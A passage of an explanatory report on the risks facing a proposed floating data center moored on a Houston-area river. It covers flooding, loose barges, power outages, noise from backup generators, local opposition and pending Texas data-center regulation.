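Rivers swollen by rain are dangerous even far from the coast. During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, more than a meter of rain fell on parts of the Houston area in a few days. Two years later, Tropical Storm Imelda tore nine barges from their moorings on the San Jacinto River, and some of them hit the Interstate 10 bridge. SHI can design a far stronger mooring than a cargo barge has, but loose barges and debris could still drift downriver into its hull. The site would need piles or a barrier upstream to catch them.

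Storms also cut off electricity. Hurricane Beryl left more than two million Houston-area customers without power in July 2024, some for over a week. Generators with 48 hours of fuel would have run out during the longer outages, and flooded roads or a closed ship channel could delay fuel deliveries. The gas plant next door might keep running, but only if its pipeline and switchyard also survived.

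Kim plans to address the storm risk by choosing sheltered, inland water, which reduces waves and some of the wind but does not remove the risk of flooding. The best evidence that SHI has dealt with flooding would be a named site with a published design flood level.

### Neighbors, noise and local opposition

In a June 2026 poll by the University of Texas and the Texas Politics Project, 56 percent of respondents opposed building data centers in their communities, including 42 percent who strongly opposed it, Inside Climate News reports. Among rural respondents, 62 percent were opposed. The pollsters asked about data centers in general, so the results do not show what people would think of one on a barge.

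Bloomberg's suggestion that floating data centers may meet less resistance has some logic, because a barge uses no farmland or drinking water. If it sits beside a power plant, it also may not need the long transmission lines that have angered landowners. Aaron Games, a rancher from Burnet County, told a legislative hearing that he did not want lines for data centers crossing his family's land, and that he was about to vote for a Democrat for the first time. A barge on an industrial waterway in Houston would be unlikely to draw that complaint.

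A floating data center could attract other objections. People near the ship channel already live beside refineries and chemical plants and may object to more engines. Anglers and shrimpers depend on Galveston Bay, where many young fish and shrimp grow up, and might oppose a large warm-water discharge upstream. Public Citizen's objection that Texas is short of electricity applies to barges too.

Mousterian says it has left out air-cooled chillers and fans, which are often the loudest equipment at a data center. Miller also relays a promise of low vibration from the cooling system. Neither statement covers the backup generators. If each of 13 generators produced 75 decibels at 7 meters, together they would produce about 57 decibels at 200 meters, just under Houston's nighttime limit of 58 for homes. Sound can carry farther over calm water, so houses on the opposite bank could hear more. With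 shore power, the generators would run only during tests and outages.

The river has not been identified, so residents have had no specific mooring site to oppose. The Army Corps of Engineers' public notice would give the location, and anyone could then comment or ask for a hearing.

Some Texas politicians want to go further than the audit. TechSpot reports that the state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, called the governor's order "all hat and no cattle" and wanted enforceable laws. Attorney General Ken Paxton proposed banning data centers from rural areas, which would make an industrial site in Houston more attractive.

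The next changes could come from the legislature, which meets from January to the end of May 2027, when SHI needs an order. Abbott wants it to pass sweeping regulations on data centers, according to FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*. In his August letter, he asked about closed-loop cooling, so the new rules could require it. SHI's design would comply if the requirement applied only to the loop touching the servers, but the company might have to replace its main cooling system if the requirement also covered the river water.
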